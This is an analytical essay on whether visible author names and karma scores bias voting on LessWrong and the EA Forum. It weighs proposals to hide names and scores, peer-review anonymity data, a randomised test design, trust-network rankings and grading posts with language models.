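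Two proposals would hide names from everyone. In *The Forum should consider anonymizing names* (June 2022), Charlie Guthmann suggested that the EA Forum hide each name until the reader clicks on it, perhaps only on posts that present arguments, or hide all names for a trial week. The LessWrong post *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* suggested publishing everything anonymously for some weeks, with a separate karma total for votes cast after the names appear. If authors earned about as many votes as before, that would suggest that readers judge each post independently.

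Neither version would measure the author effect well. Posts get most of their votes in the first few days, so the later total would be smaller regardless of what readers thought of the author. And if every post is anonymous at once, the only comparison is with earlier months, when the posts, readers and news were different.

In an early LessWrong discussion, one member proposed that a vote should count for only half a point unless the voter had hidden the author's name and the current score. Some commenters called this unfair or annoying, and one member who often changes votes after reflection expected most of their votes to count for half. Another suggested presenting the difference as a bonus for blind voters. Commenters on TurnTrout's post proposed much the same thing years later, but neither forum seems to have tried it.

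### Objections and replies

The most common objection to hiding names is that they help people decide what to read. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, told TurnTrout that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs some sign of quality before he starts. Guthmann answered that choosing by author helps only if readers have judged the authors well, and he wasn't confident in his own opinions of people in the community. One anti-kibitzer user skimmed posts to decide what to read, and preferred this to choosing by status. Another reader hid names and scores on joining LessWrong, but lost the motivation to read anything and switched them back on after about a week.

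Names can also make readers more critical. One LessWrong member knew of an author who made very good points but sometimes glossed over serious complications, and kept names visible as a reminder to read that author's posts with extra suspicion. Another member thought that seeing a respected name led people to consider views they would otherwise have dismissed. Hiding names would remove both benefits, at least until the reader had voted.

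Guy Raveh, the EA Forum member who feared that anonymity makes harmful writing easier, also argued that outsiders will take the community more seriously if its members stake their reputations on what they write. Guthmann replied that an author whose name is one click away is still accountable. In December 2025 another member cited data from the comment service Disqus suggesting that people write better comments under pseudonyms than under real names. Raveh answered that low-quality comments weren't the harm he had in mind. His objection is strong against permanent anonymity but much weaker against hiding a name for two days, because the author knows the name will appear.

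Some posts make little sense without their author's earlier work. Letters and coloured bars solve this problem within a comment thread, but a post that continues a series has to link to the earlier parts, which carry the author's name. Organisational posts are even harder to disguise, and Evan Gaensbauer argued that the EA Forum would have almost no content without them. Guthmann's narrower option avoids much of this difficulty because it hides names only on posts that present arguments. It would not reduce any advantage that well-known organisations have, but readers of a fundraising appeal need to know who is asking.

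### How often readers would guess the author

Hiding authors' names does little good if readers recognise their writing style. Several studies of peer review have tested whether reviewers can guess who wrote a paper. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, collected 2,819 reviews from three computer science conferences that hid authors' names.

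| | ASE 2016 | OOPSLA 2016 | PLDI 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that named a correct author | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Reviews with a guess that were right | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers that at least one reviewer identified | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Most reviewers didn't guess who wrote a paper, but those who did were usually right. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often but were no more accurate. At ASE, reviewers mostly relied on the paper's topic (75 responses), while 31 mentioned an obvious clue such as a reference to the authors' earlier work, and 21 had already seen a draft. Some reviewers may have had suspicions they didn't report. The researchers who ran the study had all helped run these conferences and supported hiding names.

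Other estimates of how often reviewers can identify anonymous authors vary. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a survey in which 62 percent of reviewers could not identify authors whose names were hidden, and another 17 percent could do so for at most a tenth of papers. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*, a study of a Finnish medical journal, cites earlier research in which reviewers recognised authors in up to half of cases.

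People are bad at identifying an author from a short text. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed each of 20 machine-learning researchers the titles and abstracts of five papers, with five possible authors for each paper. The researchers ranked the true author first 11 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Under the same conditions, a language model released in 2024 was right 42 percent of the time. It did about as well with junior authors as with senior ones, so it wasn't only recognising famous people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with full internet access identified the people behind pseudonymous Hacker News accounts with high precision.

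A determined forum reader could therefore unmask many authors, but few would bother if they could click to reveal the name or wait two days to see it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes having a model disguise an author's style. This could help authors who need lasting anonymity, but it would also change the text readers are judging. Unaided recognition matters more. It is probably more common on the forums than at conferences, because regular readers know the prominent writers' voices and favourite subjects, and many authors post the same text on their own blogs.

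Recognition weakens blinding without making it useless. Suppose that a name doubles a post's karma from 100 to 200, and that a quarter of readers recognise the author anyway and vote as if they could see the name. With the name hidden, the post would get:

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125

Visible names would then seem to raise karma by 60 percent (200 / 125) instead of 100 percent. If half of readers recognised the author, the apparent gain would still be 33 percent. A clear author effect would therefore be convincing even if some readers recognised the author, but a finding of no effect would be harder to interpret.

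### Why voluntary blinding can't measure the author effect

One reader of *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* wondered whether LessWrong could compare votes from people who have the anti-kibitzer, which hides names, turned on with votes from people who have it off. The forum would already have some of the data, but people who hide names worry about bias and may have been less swayed by names than other voters to begin with.

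Suppose that users who choose blinding would give well-known authors 10 percent more points than other authors, whether or not they saw names, because they think those authors write slightly better. Everyone else gives them 50 percent more for reasons that are also unrelated to names, such as a preference for the topics they cover. The comparison would show a large difference between blind and sighted voters, and an analyst would wrongly attribute it to the names.

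The same person may also use the tool only at unusual times. The reader who suggested the comparison, for example, turns it on in weeks when they expect to read a lot and have less need to filter. Blind voters also see posts in positions determined partly by the votes of people who could see the author's name.

An early LessWrong member wanted the script to record its user's votes with names shown and with names hidden, to reveal the user's own biases. This would at least compare votes by the same person. If the script also chose at random whether to hide the name on each post, the comparison would be a proper experiment on one reader, and any member could run it without the forum's help.

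### A randomised test

To measure how visible author names affect karma, a forum could randomly select submitted posts, hide the names on them for the first 48 hours, and record every post's karma at the end of that period. Because the selection is random, the posts with and without names should be equally good on average. The forum would have to exclude organisational posts and parts of a series, and tell authors in advance so that they could decline before the selection.

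The analyst would compare the average logarithm of karma in the two groups. Suppose that log karma has a standard deviation of 1. With natural logarithms that is about 1.4 doublings, close to the spread assumed earlier for the pseudonym test. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / (log of the ratio)²

20 percent difference: 15.68 / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 470 posts

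50 percent difference: 15.68 / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 95 posts

*The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* counts 4,244 LessWrong posts in 2024. At that rate, collecting 940 posts would take about eleven and a half weeks. But an average over all authors could miss the effect, since hiding names might reduce votes for well-known authors and increase them for unknown ones. The forum would have to decide in advance who counts as well known and analyse their posts separately. If every post were eligible and well-known authors wrote a quarter of them, detecting a 20 percent difference among their posts would take nearly eleven months, and a 50 percent difference about two months. Using each author's past karma to predict a post's score would shorten the test. If past karma explained 30 percent of the variance in log karma, the test would need about 330 posts per group instead of 470.

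A change in readership would complicate the result. If hiding a famous author's name cut a post's readers from 1,000 to 800, its karma would fall by a fifth even if everyone who read it judged it as before. That loss is part of the author effect, but it comes from readers' choice of what to open and is not evidence of biased judgement. The forum should therefore count readers as well as votes. Even the share of readers who vote would need careful interpretation, because people who open a post without knowing its author may be more interested in its subject.

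Posts also compete for attention, so hiding the author's name on one post can raise another post's karma. Suppose two equally good posts by equally famous authors would get 100 karma each. If hiding one name moves 10 points to the other post, the scores become 90 and 110. The visible name would then appear to give a 22 percent advantage, although hiding both names would bring the scores back to 100 each. A forum could reduce this problem by hiding names on only a small share of posts, but the test would take longer.

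Names could leak through email digests, RSS feeds, GreaterWrong and the author's own social media. A missing name might also attract curious readers. A neutral label in its place would help a little, but only hiding every name would remove the novelty, and that would leave no named posts for comparison.

The analyst should keep posts even if readers recognised the author or clicked to reveal the name. PLDI, one of the three conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, accepted 22 percent of papers for which reviewers correctly guessed an author, compared with 7 percent of papers with no guess. One possible reason is that reviewers more readily linked work they admired with researchers they knew. If forum readers do the same, dropping those posts would remove some of the best ones, but only from the group with hidden names.

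One commenter on TurnTrout's post had spent hundreds of hours on randomised tests for social platforms and had learned almost nothing useful from them. But Taylor and colleagues ran their hidden-name experiment for 89 weeks, and a test on posts would need only a score and a reader count for each post. The forum could also follow that experiment by hiding names from a random 5 percent of viewers. Votes on the same post could then be compared with and without the name, so differences in quality between posts would matter much less. That version would miss the extra readers a post gains from early votes for a known name, because the other 95 percent of viewers would still decide where the post appeared.

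A theoretical computer science conference has tried hiding authors' names until reviewers had submitted their reviews. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, reports that reviewers changed their overall score in 7.1 percent of reviews after learning the names. If forum voters behaved similarly, revealing the name after a vote would change about one vote in fourteen, so letting people revise their votes would matter little.

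### Hiding the score

Hiding names doesn't stop readers from following the current score. TurnTrout therefore proposed hiding a comment's karma and agreement totals for its first hour, and moving them below the text. Reddit already lets its communities hide recent scores. The EA Forum once built an experimental setting that let experienced authors hide the karma of comments on their own posts. It left agreement votes visible, and so few people knew about it that someone reported it as a bug. Nobody seems to have published results from hiding scores on the forums.

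Hiding scores would stop people from copying them when they vote. Early votes would still move a post up or down the page, and people could guess its score from its position. Readers would also lose a quick way to choose among comments, which was Habryka's main objection.

Habryka also wanted scores to stay visible so that he could rescue posts. He often gives a strong upvote to a post that has sunk for what he considers a poor reason, then removes it if others vote the post back up. At −5, a post disappears even from the page that lists everything. By the end of the exchange he thought hiding early scores might be right for comments on posts, though not for posts themselves. He also suggested that the site collapse a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it, so that a single strong downvote couldn't collapse it. This wouldn't require hiding scores.

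### Young's alternative rankings

Nathan Young's *Improving Karma* proposed replacing karma as the EA Forum's main ranking. Young rated eight options on how easy they would be to build and how close they would come to an ideal ranking, which would order posts by how much they help improve the world.

| Option | Ease (out of 10) | Closeness to ideal (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Count only about 50 users chosen by the Centre for Effective Altruism | 10 | 7 |
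| Forecast the next review | 10 | 9 |
| Move community posts down (already done) | 10 | 5 |
| Let each reader choose whose votes count | 2 | 8 |
| Count only the users whom most readers choose | 2 | 8.5 |
| Rank posts by machine learning | 0 | 6.5 |
| Divide the Forum into subforums | 0 | 6 to 9 |
| Let people buy and sell credit for a post's impact | 0 | 10 |

The ratings are Young's guesses. Young also estimated that a better ranking would be worth about $8 million a year on average, with a 5 percent chance of losing $9 million or more and a 5 percent chance of gaining at least $250 million. Most of the estimated value came from the hope that better incentives would lead more people to write posts that redirect large donations. A commenter found that the software had misread one of Young's ranges. Correcting it left the average at about $8 million, but with a 50 percent chance of almost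 no benefit.

Forecasting a later review reduces the influence of early votes and passing events, because a bettor gains nothing by rewarding a joke that everyone will forget. But it keeps any bias the reviewers will have, so if they favour famous authors, a good forecaster will rank those authors higher. Forecasts on LessWrong can also be partly self-fulfilling, because the gold karma on a post forecast to do well may attract attention that leads to a nomination.

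Two groups have tried using prediction markets to assess posts. Young's *Forum ranking system prototype* (September 2022) ranked entries to a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy by their odds on the prediction site Manifold. One commenter noticed that the three posts with the best odds were also the top three on the Forum, although another found that the list had left out some entries. LessWrong's markets on its Annual Review have lasted longer, but few people trade in them. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* estimates that a correct bet was worth about ten cents even when Manifold still paid out real money. Some markets had no traders and stayed at their opening probability of 14 percent.

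Counting only chosen users' votes would help specialist posts if those users were specialists, and it would make popular topics less dominant. But these voters would still see authors' names, follow early votes and favour conclusions they agreed with, perhaps more than the whole membership does if the people choosing them pick users who think alike. Scores would also depend on fewer votes, only two or three for a typical post if 5 percent of a 50-user panel voted on it. LessWrong has published separate Review results for high-karma users, but neither forum seems to have used a chosen panel to rank everyday posts.

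### Trust networks

EigenKarma automatically chooses whose votes count for each reader. When a reader upvotes someone, the reader's trust in that person increases, and some of that trust passes to the people that person has upvoted. Each reader sees a karma total based on their own network, so there is no overall score.

In a simplified version, suppose that a reader has given three quarters of their upvotes to user A, that A has given half of theirs to user B, and that trust halves at the second step. The reader's trust in B is:

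3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.19

An upvote from B adds 0.19 points to the total this reader sees, but nothing to the total seen by someone with no link to B. Upvotes from a thousand fake accounts would also add nothing, unless somebody in the reader's network had upvoted those accounts.

The system protects readers from manipulation and from crowds whose judgement they don't trust. It could strengthen the author effect, because people who upvote a famous writer would also give weight to whatever that writer likes. Critics expected it to increase groupthink and shut out newcomers, whom nobody yet trusts. It also exposes people's preferences, because anyone could open a new account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts.

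Volunteers built a prototype and were testing it in a few small communities in early 2023, but a later comment on LessWrong describes the project as basically abandoned. Finkelbaum, an EA Forum member, recalls that Habryka's early plans for the new LessWrong included a version of the idea, in which a vote's weight would depend on how many trustworthy users had upvoted the voter, but couldn't find out what became of the plan. The current weighted votes partly resemble it, but every reader sees the same total, regardless of whom they trust.

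### Grades from language models

Young gave machine learning a score of zero for ease in 2022, but language models can now grade every new post at little cost. Their grades don't depend on early votes or the hour of posting, and they can grade technical posts that only a few members would open. A forum could also remove the author's name and the post's karma before grading.

Removing the author's name may not be enough to blind a grader, and a model may be harder to blind than a human voter. The model that Gloire and Mitra tested picked the right author from an abstract far more often than people did. Model grading also doesn't solve the problems of length, tone and confident mistakes, and authors could learn to write for the grader.

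Researchers have graded EA Forum posts and built a writing assistant from the results, but neither forum appears to rank posts by such grades. A modest first use would be to find posts with high grades and little karma and have people read them. The EA Forum's moderators already pick about six posts a week and could draw some candidates from this group. If they judged the posts without seeing the grades, and mixed in some randomly chosen low-karma posts, they would also learn whether high grades help identify good work that voters miss.
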